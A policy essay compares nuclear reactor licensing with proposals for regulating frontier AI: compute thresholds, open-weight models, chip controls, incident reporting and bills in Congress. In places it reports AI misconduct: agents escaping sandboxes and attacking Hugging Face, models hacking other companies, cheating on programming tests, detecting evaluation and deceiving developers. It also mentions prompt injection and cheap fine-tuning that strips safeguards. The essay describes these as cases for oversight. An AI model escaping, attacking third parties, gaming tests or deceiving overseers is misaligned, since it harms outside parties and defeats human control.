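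Ellis lists "essentially identical technology" among the reasons that INPO works. This is only partly true. The NRC counts about 80 different designs among the 94 reactors it regulates, but the plants do share parts and procedures. Salem's lesson was useful to plants with different reactors because they used similar breakers, and it stayed useful for decades because those plants kept using the breakers. The average reactor in operation is around 32 years old, according to GRS, a German nuclear safety organization.

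Reporting an incident doesn't guarantee that anyone will learn from it. Operators at Davis-Besse dealt with a stuck valve 18 months before the same problem occurred at Three Mile Island, but the warning didn't reach Three Mile Island's operators. The industry built much of its present system for sharing operating experience because of that failure to pass on the warning.

### Who can train a frontier model

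Fewer companies can build the most capable AI models than operate nuclear reactors in the United States. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, starts with any developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Probably only about five companies exceed its top-tier thresholds of $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes one sponsor describing the bill's targets as a "handful of companies".

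The arithmetic of training explains why there are so few. Nvidia's H100 chip, which came out in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40% of that in practice:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

That is about 32,000 chips running for three months, which would cost around $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. Newer chips need less time, but the leading companies have also moved well past 10²⁶. The data centers they use are visible from space and draw as much electricity as a city. So a regulator today could find every American company at the frontier without much trouble.

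A fixed threshold covers more companies every year, though. GPT-4 was the first model known to have used more than 10²⁵ operations, in March 2023. Epoch AI, which tracks AI development, had counted more than 30 such models by June 2025.

Better methods cause the opposite problem, because they let dangerous models fall below the threshold. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months, the central estimate by Ho and colleagues. After three years, it would have fallen by a factor of about 23. The $140 million model would then cost around $6 million to train and use about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The true pace is uncertain, so nobody can say exactly when a given threshold will stop working.

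In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, below even the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. V3 did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o on many tests. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, not counting its earlier research and experiments.

Regulators can lower a threshold to keep up, but doing so will cover more and more harmless projects. The spending test in the FRONTIER Act avoids this problem because it depends on the company's size, but it would miss a small company with a very good idea.

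### Who can run one, or change it

Operating a reactor takes a license and hundreds of trained people, whereas anyone who has a computer with enough memory can download and run an open-weight model.

A trillion-parameter model compressed to four bits per parameter takes up half a terabyte and fits on one server with eight good chips, which anyone with a credit card can rent for a few tens of dollars an hour. A 30-billion-parameter model compressed the same way takes up about 15 gigabytes and runs on a gaming computer. Many millions of people could therefore run an open-weight model, and nobody keeps a list of those who do.

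These models matter more because they don't appear to be far behind. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. An earlier Epoch estimate, based on a different measure, was about a year. Both may understate the gap, because some developers tune their models to the tests and closed developers have stronger unreleased models. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that the gap is longer than a year.

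Users can also remove the developer's safeguards. In 2023 Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 on extra training that made a version of Meta's Llama 2 comply with most harmful requests and left its other abilities intact. Spending $200 would not trigger any threshold based on training cost. Modifying a reactor dangerously requires access to the site, where other people work.

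Regulators could still intervene when the developer decides to publish a model. The developer is a known company, and an agency could require it to show that the model would be safe in anyone's hands, even with its safeguards removed. This is the only opportunity, because nobody can recall a file that a million people have copied. The NRC, by contrast, could tell plants to test their breakers years after installing them. An American license also wouldn't bind the Chinese companies that publish the best open-weight models.

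### Chips and uranium

If regulators can't keep track of everyone who runs a model, they might track the hardware instead. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that this won't work the way it does for nuclear technology, because a few countries can withhold uranium and plutonium from everyone else, but AI has no comparable input. Chips are the nearest equivalent, and they expect control over chips to be temporary and incomplete.

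Judged by their production bottlenecks, advanced AI chips are at least as easy to control as enriched uranium. Uranium is about as common in the Earth's crust as tin, and countries control reactor fuel mainly at enrichment, a difficult industrial process that few of them have mastered. Advanced AI chips have similar bottlenecks. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make.

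Keeping track of chips after they leave the factory is harder. Inspectors can detect traces of uranium, but a chip gives off only heat, like every other computer. Manufacturers sell millions of AI chips a year, and most buyers want them for ordinary tasks such as ranking videos or forecasting the weather. In the nuclear industry, losing track of enough material for a single bomb would be an international emergency, but smugglers move AI chips in large numbers. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Those 140,000 chips would be enough for four of the three-month training runs calculated above, if one company could gather them all.

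People can also use chips remotely, whereas nuclear fuel heats only the reactor it is in. A company in Shenzhen can train a model on chips in Malaysia. For years, US export rules focused on where chips went, so Chinese companies rented chips abroad that they could not import. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

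The rule sensibly makes data center owners responsible for knowing their customers. Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that cloud companies act as intermediaries for regulators in this way, since they can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long without reading the customer's data. A customer could still hide behind a shell company or split its work among several providers.

The comparison between uranium and AI chips fails mainly on the amount needed. A bare sphere of pure uranium-235 must weigh about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction. Surrounding it with material that reflects neutrons lowers that figure, but only to a limit set by physics. These amounts are fixed, so an inspector can say how much missing uranium is too much. A similar threshold for chips would soon be out of date, because better training methods keep reducing the number needed to train a model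 of a given capability.

Distillation reduces it further. A developer has a strong model answer many questions and trains a weaker model on the answers, which gives the weaker model some of the strong model's ability without repeating the strong model's training. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 questions with worked answers from one of Google's models and trained an open-weight model on them. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The resulting model did better on competition mathematics than o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

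This example is a little misleading, because the open-weight model had already cost a great deal to train, and the new training mostly improved its use of abilities it already had. A distilled model also tends to remain less capable than the model whose outputs it was trained on. So distillation makes it much cheaper to follow the leading developers but does little to help anyone overtake them. Closed developers can slow distillation by watching for customers who send suspiciously many questions, though 1,000 questions would be hard to detect.

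### Whether AI companies learn from one another's accidents

Until recently, an AI company that had an accident did not have to report it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois now have frontier AI laws that include incident reporting. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. The state keeps the reports confidential and is due to start publishing anonymized summaries in 2027.

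The FRONTIER Act would shorten the deadline to 72 hours nationwide. A developer would have to report stolen parameters, a model that deceived its developer to get around controls, or a loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt. This list is good because regulators can learn almost as much from near misses like Salem's as from accidents, and near misses happen more often. However, the bill requires very little information in the reports and gives the agency that receives them no power to investigate, whereas the NRC can send people to examine equipment such as the breaker at Salem.

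The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July showed how badly this is needed. The public first heard about it from Hugging Face and learned who was responsible five days later. The AI Incident Database, a volunteer catalog, had about 1,600 entries by then, but its editors rely largely on news stories and can't make a company answer questions.

The companies have begun to share information. Lawfare notes that every major frontier lab except Elon Musk's xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in 2025 to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on the record of nuclear power and aviation to argue that such groups can be useful. Like INPO, the Forum helps its members share information, but it doesn't inspect or grade them, which is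 the part of INPO's work that led to executives losing their jobs. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a stronger body, with industry funding, that could test models for up to 30 days before release, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

Whether AI companies would accept an INPO depends on whether they are hostages of each other, and some evidence suggests they are. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it the same week that the Hugging Face attack became public, and one of them cited the escape as a reason. The bill would bind all of OpenAI's competitors. But Ellis also attributes INPO's success to conditions that AI companies mostly lack. Utilities served separate regions, barely competed, and had no secrets worth protecting. An AI company might gain customers from a rival's accident, and the details of how it trains its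 models are among its most valuable property. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* describes similar difficulties in the oil industry, which looked at copying INPO after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill.

Lessons from an AI model may also lose value when the model is replaced a few months later. A precise finding, such as the phrase that makes one model misbehave, may be useless for its successor.

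More general lessons last longer. In 2022, programmers were already tricking language models with instructions hidden in documents, and four years later companies are still defending against it. Models from several developers have learned to cheat on programming tests and to detect when someone is evaluating them. Sandboxes, access rules and alarms, which are comparable to a nuclear plant's circuit breakers, also change more slowly than the models inside them, so a company could learn a lot from a competitor's misconfigured network. A developer can also apply a lesson faster than any utility, because it can update a hosted model for all its users overnight, whereas American plants took years to separate their cables after the Browns Ferry fire.

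Experience with AI can accumulate, but learning from it requires detailed reports on the causes of incidents, and companies have the least incentive to share those details.

### How long a license could work

The case for licensing frontier developers now is that they are few, rich and easy to find. They need enormous data centers, which need chips from a supply chain with two or three bottlenecks. A regulator that waited for the technology to stabilize might have to oversee many more companies.

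The argument against such a license is that it would control only the newest models, and only for a while. If open-weight models catch up within a year, anything dangerous that a licensed company builds will soon be available from someone without a license, and the rules will burden only the careful companies.

The second argument is stronger for some dangers than for others. It is very strong for misuse, because a criminal can wait until a free model is capable enough. A license would delay misuse by perhaps three months to a year, and the value of that delay would depend on how people used it. Software companies could use the licensed model to find and repair flaws in their own products before attackers had anything as good. A year is a long time for that work, but hospitals would probably need longer to prepare for a new virus.

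The argument is weaker for loss of control. The model most likely to escape its developer is usually the newest and most capable one, and for its first months only a few companies have it. The number of chips also matters, because someone with one rented server can run a handful of capable agents, while a frontier developer can run hundreds of thousands at once. The same abilities will eventually spread to everyone, but the first accident with a new level of ability will probably happen at a company the regulator already knows.

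## Whether regulation found these conditions or created them

Reactors didn't meet all of these preconditions at first, so AI's failure to meet one today doesn't prove that reactor-style rules can never work for it. In the mid-1950s, engineers understood the physics of a chain reaction, and everyone knew who the operators were. But nobody had a good list of failures, records of how often parts broke, a standard way to inspect a vessel in service, or a settled design.

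### Licenses before the evidence

Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, date the start of American nuclear regulation to 1946, when Congress made reactors a government monopoly. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors and told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to make sure that the plants it licensed gave the public adequate protection, but left the AEC to decide what was adequate. The AEC issued its licensing rules, known as Part 50, in 1956. The country's first full-scale civilian power plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, opened almost two years later. WASH-1400, the first serious estimate of how often cores might melt, came 18 years after that.

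A company needed one permit to build a plant and another to run it. It could get the first before finishing the design if the AEC was reasonably confident that research would answer the open safety questions in time. Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor about 30 miles from Detroit, was an early test of this approach. The AEC issued its construction permit even though the agency's expert advisers had said in June 1956 that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor would be safe at that site. A smaller reactor of the same general type had partly melted in Idaho in 1955.

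Labor unions sued, and in 1961 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the AEC could put off its final judgment on safety until the company asked to run the plant. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that the momentum would be on the company's side once it had spent millions. The AEC later let Fermi 1 operate. In 1966 a metal plate came loose from a liner that the designers had added late as a safety measure. The plate blocked the flow of coolant and part of the core melted, though nobody outside the plant was hurt.

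### Distance in place of analysis

The government kept its own early reactors far from people. In 1950 a committee under the physicist Edward Teller proposed a rule for how much empty land a reactor needed around it:

R = 0.01 × √P

R is the radius of the empty area in miles, and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. Because of the square root, the area grows in direct proportion to the power. A reactor producing 1,000 kilowatts of heat needed about a third of a mile of empty land in every direction. A modern one producing 3,000 megawatts would need 17 miles, or an area of more than 900 square miles.

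The rule required very little knowledge because it assumed that the reactor had no containment building and that much of its radioactive material would escape. Nobody had to work out how an accident would happen. But power companies want plants near their customers, and engineers soon proposed enclosing reactors in steel so that they would need less land around them. At West Milton, New York, General Electric put a prototype submarine reactor inside a steel sphere 225 feet across.

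In 1962 the AEC wrote this exchange of distance for containment into its rules. An applicant had to show by calculation that a person at the edge of the site would receive less than 25 rem of radiation in the two hours after a severe accident, a dose too low to make most people ill right away. The calculation assumed that the containment would hold and leak only slowly. Under the 1950 rule, Indian Point 2, north of New York City, would have needed nearly 17 miles of empty land in each direction. Its owner, Consolidated Edison, built it with about a third of a mile. The company had even applied to build a large reactor in Queens, across the river from Manhattan, but gave up in 1964 after local opposition and doubts among the AEC's staff.

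### Reactors that outgrew experience

When the AEC adopted the 1962 rule, the largest commercial reactors in the United States produced 200 to 300 megawatts of electricity. By 1966 utilities were ordering plants of more than 1,000 megawatts, although nobody had yet run a commercial reactor half that size. Utilities expected bigger plants to produce cheaper electricity, and General Electric and Westinghouse were competing so hard for orders that they sold some early plants at a loss.

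The larger size weakened the case for containment. Decay heat grows in proportion to a core's power, but the surface that sheds the heat grows more slowly. If one core has five times the power of another, with the same shape and the same power per cubic foot, it has to shed about 1.7 times (the cube root of 5) as much heat through each square foot of its surface. In 1967 an AEC task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge recognized that a melted core might breach the containment as well as the vessel. The best protection was then to keep the core from melting, which made the hearings on emergency cooling a few years later so important.

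The AEC went on issuing permits while the research caught up. In 1973 it also issued guidance telling companies not to seek licenses, for the next several years, for reactors producing more than 3,800 megawatts of heat, so that manufacturers and regulators could gain experience with the sizes they already had. The most powerful American reactor today produces only about 16% more than that limit.

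### What physics supplied and what people added

The most important condition came from physics, because decay heat follows the same curve under any government. But physics also allows dangerous designs like Chernobyl's, and regulators needed rules such as Criterion 11 to exclude them.

Operators were easy to find partly because reactors are large and partly because of the law. Until 1964 the government owned all the enriched uranium in the United States and the AEC leased it to the utilities, so the AEC knew who was running a power reactor.

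Regulators also inherited a great deal of knowledge about steel. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state wrote rules for boilers, and within ten years the American Society of Mechanical Engineers had published a national code. The society added a section for nuclear vessels in 1963, and the AEC made it mandatory in 1971. An inspector who compares a crack with the largest flaw the code allows is therefore relying on work that began long before nuclear reactors existed.

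Inspectors can examine steel easily only if they can reach it, and in some early plants important welds were almost inaccessible once the reactor was running. Criterion 32, which the Atomic Energy Commission adopted in 1971, requires designers to leave access for inspecting the important parts of the cooling system. Much of the data behind probabilistic risk assessment also exists because rules required plants to keep testing their equipment. Taxpayers funded most of the experiments on melting fuel and brittle cladding.

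So regulators created or improved at least three of the five conditions: lists of failures, access to hardware and, as licensing grew more expensive, slow change. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to regulate AI before the science is ready. But the AEC paid for research on materials that would behave the same way the following year. It would have learned much less of lasting use if it had paid to test a metal that manufacturers replaced every four months.

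### Rules written for one kind of reactor

The Navy chose water-cooled reactors for its submarines, Shippingport's design grew out of that work, and by the late 1960s nearly every American utility was buying light-water reactors. So the AEC and later the NRC wrote detailed rules about zirconium fuel tubes, broken pipes and emergency cooling water. Many of these rules make no sense for a molten-salt reactor that dissolves its fuel in the coolant, because it has no fuel tubes to keep below 2,200°F and its fuel is already liquid in normal operation, so "core melt" doesn't describe an accident.

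Companies with such designs had to ask for exemptions. In 2019 Congress ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to write rules that would suit any type of reactor, and the agency finished them, as Part 53, in March 2026. The NRC's *NRC Unveils First New Reactor Licensing Process in Decades to Speed Deployment* (2026) describes Part 53 as the first new set of rules for initial reactor licensing since 1989. *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that some companies and advocates considered earlier drafts too rigid or even unusable. An NRC official now expects the agency to approve designs within 18 months and the cost of an application to fall by half or more. In 2023 the NRC estimated that the new rules would save $54 million to $68 million for a single applicant, counting both the company's costs and the agency's.

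Part 53 is less tied to one reactor design because it relies more on risk analysis. Engineers can calculate the dose that someone at the site boundary would receive in an accident, whatever the reactor's coolant, and a regulator can limit that dose. AI rules that would survive a change of design need a similar quantity, one that every model has, that tracks the harm people care about, and that someone can calculate beforehand. Every model has a pretraining loss, but it doesn't track that harm.

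### Too strict, or too weak

Supporters of nuclear power have long complained that regulation made it slow and expensive. According to President Trump's 2025 order to overhaul the NRC, the government authorized 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorized since had entered commercial operation. Coal plants, whose smoke kills people, produced much of the electricity that reactors might have supplied. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide. An overcautious regulator can therefore do more harm than the accidents it prevents.

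I think this complaint is largely right about the harm but overstates how much of the cost came from regulation. Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and colleagues (2020) found that indirect expenses, such as engineering and supervision, accounted for 72% of the rise in American reactor construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules caused some of that increase, but so did poor planning and workers waiting for materials. High interest rates and weak demand for electricity also hurt the industry.

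Rule changes during construction were especially costly. After the accidents at Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island, builders had to redesign systems and sometimes tear out finished work. Part of this cost arose because regulators had licensed plants before they understood them well. AI developers could face the same problem if a regulator approves their data centers and training methods now and changes the requirements after an accident.

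Other critics think the NRC is becoming too weak. In June 2025 Trump fired one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said the president gave no cause. Chernobyl suggests that a regulator's independence is worth protecting, because Soviet people who knew about the reactor's flaws couldn't make anyone fix them.

In 2025 Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory announced a project to use AI to draft the engineering and safety reports that applicants submit for nuclear licenses. Researchers at the AI Now Institute object that engineers find hazards by doing the analysis themselves, and that a language model could produce a convincing report without anyone having done that analysis.

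The NRC is using AI as well. Its deputy chief AI officer, Basia Sall, said in June that AI was shortening reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). That could be harmless, or even an improvement if it gives reviewers more time to think. But if one language model drafts an application and a similar model helps check it, both may miss the same error, which would be a common-cause failure in the licensing process itself.

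### What the bills in Congress would build

Congress could try to create some of the missing conditions for AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills as they stood in early December. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. All three would have to be reintroduced in January, when a new Congress meets.

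Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill comes closest to a reactor license because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verification organizations would do the checking. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

Requiring approval at release puts the burden of proof on the developer, as reactor licensing does. It also assumes that tests before release can predict what a model will do afterwards, when people use it in ways the testers never tried. And it comes too late if a model escapes during development, as OpenAI's did in July.

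The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier, with government evaluators working inside AI companies and testing models before the companies use them even internally. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill in November and have since released a discussion draft. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Jacobs justifies the bill by pointing to models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

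The SAFE draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. CAISI could also require human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Such rules would create the fifth precondition, slow change, by law. The AEC's 1973 limit on reactor size is a precedent, and it was easy to apply because everyone agreed on how to measure a megawatt.

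Limits on AI would be harder to set. If CAISI capped the computation in a training run but methods kept improving at the pace Ho and colleagues estimated, the effect would be the same as multiplying that computation by 2.8 each year. CAISI would therefore have to limit capabilities as well, using tests that companies have a strong incentive to game.

Hashim and colleagues object mainly that most of the SAFE draft's measures would take 18 months to begin, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. At its past rate, OpenAI would release about five models in those 18 months.

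The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six House sponsors from both parties for the original bill, but its Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined Representative Lori Trahan's revised version. The July version would have created a public registry of large developers and required them to disclose who ultimately owns them, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post. These requirements would secure the third precondition, identifiable operators, while that is still fairly easy.

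The July bill also required the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the verifier would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This is a much looser test than the NRC's safety goals, which don't allow more risk because the electricity is useful. To apply the test honestly, a verifier would need an estimate of the total risk, which nobody can calculate for a general-purpose model. The government would also have to justify any emergency order to stop a model, and the order would last 45 days at first, whereas a nuclear company has to justify running its reactor.

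*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November 2026 proposal that names no author, borrows more openly from nuclear regulation. Federal agencies would have six months to define and publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent federal examiners, modeled partly on those at nuclear plants, would work inside the companies with full access to their models and facilities.

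The framework cites two models for its levels, and they depend on different kinds of knowledge. The Department of Energy sorts many of its nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold, so an analyst can compare the inventory with a table. Biosafety levels rely more on judgment about an organism, such as how it spreads and whether doctors can treat the disease. AI is closer to biosafety, and Anthropic has loosely based its safety levels on biosafety levels since 2023. Experts can agree that a model belongs in a high category before they can calculate its risk, but they may disagree when a new model does something the categories don't cover.

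| Proposal | Main tools | What it assumes | What it would help build |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Tests predict behavior after release | Evidence that developers must produce to get approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Embedded evaluators, limits on growth | Evaluators can recognize danger and measure capability | Slower change and experienced inspectors |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Registry, private verifiers, incident reports | Verifiers can weigh benefits against catastrophic risk | Identifiable operators and a record of failures |
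| November framework | Hazard levels, resident examiners | Agencies can rank hazards in advance | A shared list of hazards |

All four depend to some extent on tests that don't exist or that nobody fully trusts. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized an OpenAI blueprint for federal rules on these grounds. It wrote that the blueprint's duties were presented as a list but had to be carried out in sequence, because severe-risk evaluations and outside audits relied on methods that someone still had to develop. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner op-ed supporting an earlier version of Obernolte and Trahan's bill, argued that the government should license private verifiers "because the tests don't exist yet."

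Competition among verifiers might produce better tests, but it might also produce easier ones, because developers would choose which verifier to hire. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* instead proposed a federal testing program whose stated purpose was to give Congress data for later oversight. That is closer to how the AEC learned about cladding, and it would probably be a better use of the first few years than writing a detailed rulebook.

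### Building AI that is easier to regulate

Criterion 32 required reactor designers to leave room for inspectors, and a law could make similar demands of AI developers. Today's reasoning models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language that monitors can read. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues (2025), from several AI companies and research institutes, urged developers to measure how well this monitoring works and to consider it when choosing how to train a model. A regulator could go further and refuse to approve models whose reasoning people can't read. The written steps are an incomplete record, but inspection would be even harder without them.

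Making the model's internal calculation readable takes far more computation. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models with nearly all their parameters set to zero, so that each part connected to only a few others. They could then trace complete mechanisms for simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text in a program. But these models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. No company would build a commercial product this way unless the law forced all its competitors to do the same.

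Narrower systems are more practical. A model that only predicts the shapes of proteins can't write a phishing email, so an assessor has far fewer failures to list. Developers can also keep particular knowledge out of a general model. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering barely affected the models' performance on unrelated tasks, and they resisted 10,000 steps of extra training meant to teach them the missing material. They could still use dangerous information if someone included it in a request. Filtering would be especially useful for open-weight models, whose users can strip out most other safeguards, but a much more capable model might work out the missing facts for itself.

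The most ambitious proposal is close to a reactor license in form. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues describe a system with three parts:

- A world model predicts what the AI's actions would do to its surroundings.
- A safety specification says which outcomes are unacceptable.
- A verifier checks whether an action, or the AI as a whole, stays within the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof that others can check.

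In reactor licensing, the computer code that simulates a pipe break is the world model, the 2,200°F limit is part of the specification, and the calculation shows that the plant meets it. This approach is attractive for AI because the AI can remain a black box as long as something else checks its proposed actions. It could work for an AI that balances a power grid, since engineers have good equations for electricity and can specify which voltages are too high. It is much less promising for an AI that gives people advice, because the check would require a dependable model of how people respond and an exact definition of harming them. A proof based on a wrong world model would also be unreliable, as would a reactor calculation that left out the worst accident.

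Developers can already prove properties of the ordinary software around a model. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that, in a project with the company Theorem, Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after having to fix bugs. People had needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of a small operating system. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a much simpler program checks every step.

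This could make sandboxes much stronger, and I expect regulators could use it before any other technical route. But each proof covers only what its author specified. One shows only that single-threaded test programs built from a library for a certain type of chip can't crash from a memory error on inputs up to a set size. OpenAI's research model reached the internet in September through a configuration error, which a proof about the code alone would not have caught. A regulator could ask for proofs that include the configuration, and could require them for the few parts of a sandbox that everything else depends on.

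### Refusing a license until the science exists

Rules can shape a design, but they can't provide scientific knowledge that engineers lack. Criterion 32 helped because engineers already knew what a crack was and how deep it could safely get. Inspectors have no comparable knowledge of a model's parameters. Licensing a model anyway might even do harm by persuading the public that someone had checked that it was safe.

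People who want to stop the most dangerous AI development reasonably reply that a regulator can refuse to allow it without being able to predict a model's behavior. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. To enforce such a ban, a regulator would need to find the developers and recognize when their work violates it.

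A 1976 California law blocks new nuclear plants until the federal government has approved a demonstrated way to dispose of highly radioactive waste permanently. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, accepting that the state's reasons were economic. The country still has no permanent disposal site for used reactor fuel, and California has approved no new plants. The law didn't produce the disposal technology it required, partly because the utilities that wanted to build plants couldn't meet the condition themselves.

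Drug regulation helped create the evidence it relied on. In 1962 Congress required companies to show through well-controlled studies that new drugs worked. Statisticians had already developed the randomized trial, but many companies ran good trials only once they needed them for approval. The companies could run these trials themselves and expected to profit from them.

AI developers, like the drug companies, have the money and the incentive to meet a condition. But drug companies in 1962 knew what a good trial looked like, whereas nobody yet knows what evidence would show that a highly capable model won't act against its developers. Refusing licenses would lead many talented people to work on that question, but they might not find an answer. Meanwhile, people would go without any benefits of the delayed models, and developers in other countries might continue. A refusal is therefore easier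 to defend if it covers only a narrow class of models and the regulator publishes what research would end it.

Regulators could also draw the line without a complete science. Teller's committee knew very little about how reactors might fail, so it used the one number it could measure and demanded far more land around each reactor than later regulators did. A limit on training computation would be similarly crude, but it could apply before a training run begins. The timing matters because, as Douglas noticed about Fermi 1, a project becomes harder to refuse once money has been spent on it. AI companies are spending tens of billions of dollars on data centers for models that nobody has yet shown to be safe, and each finished data center will add to that pressure.
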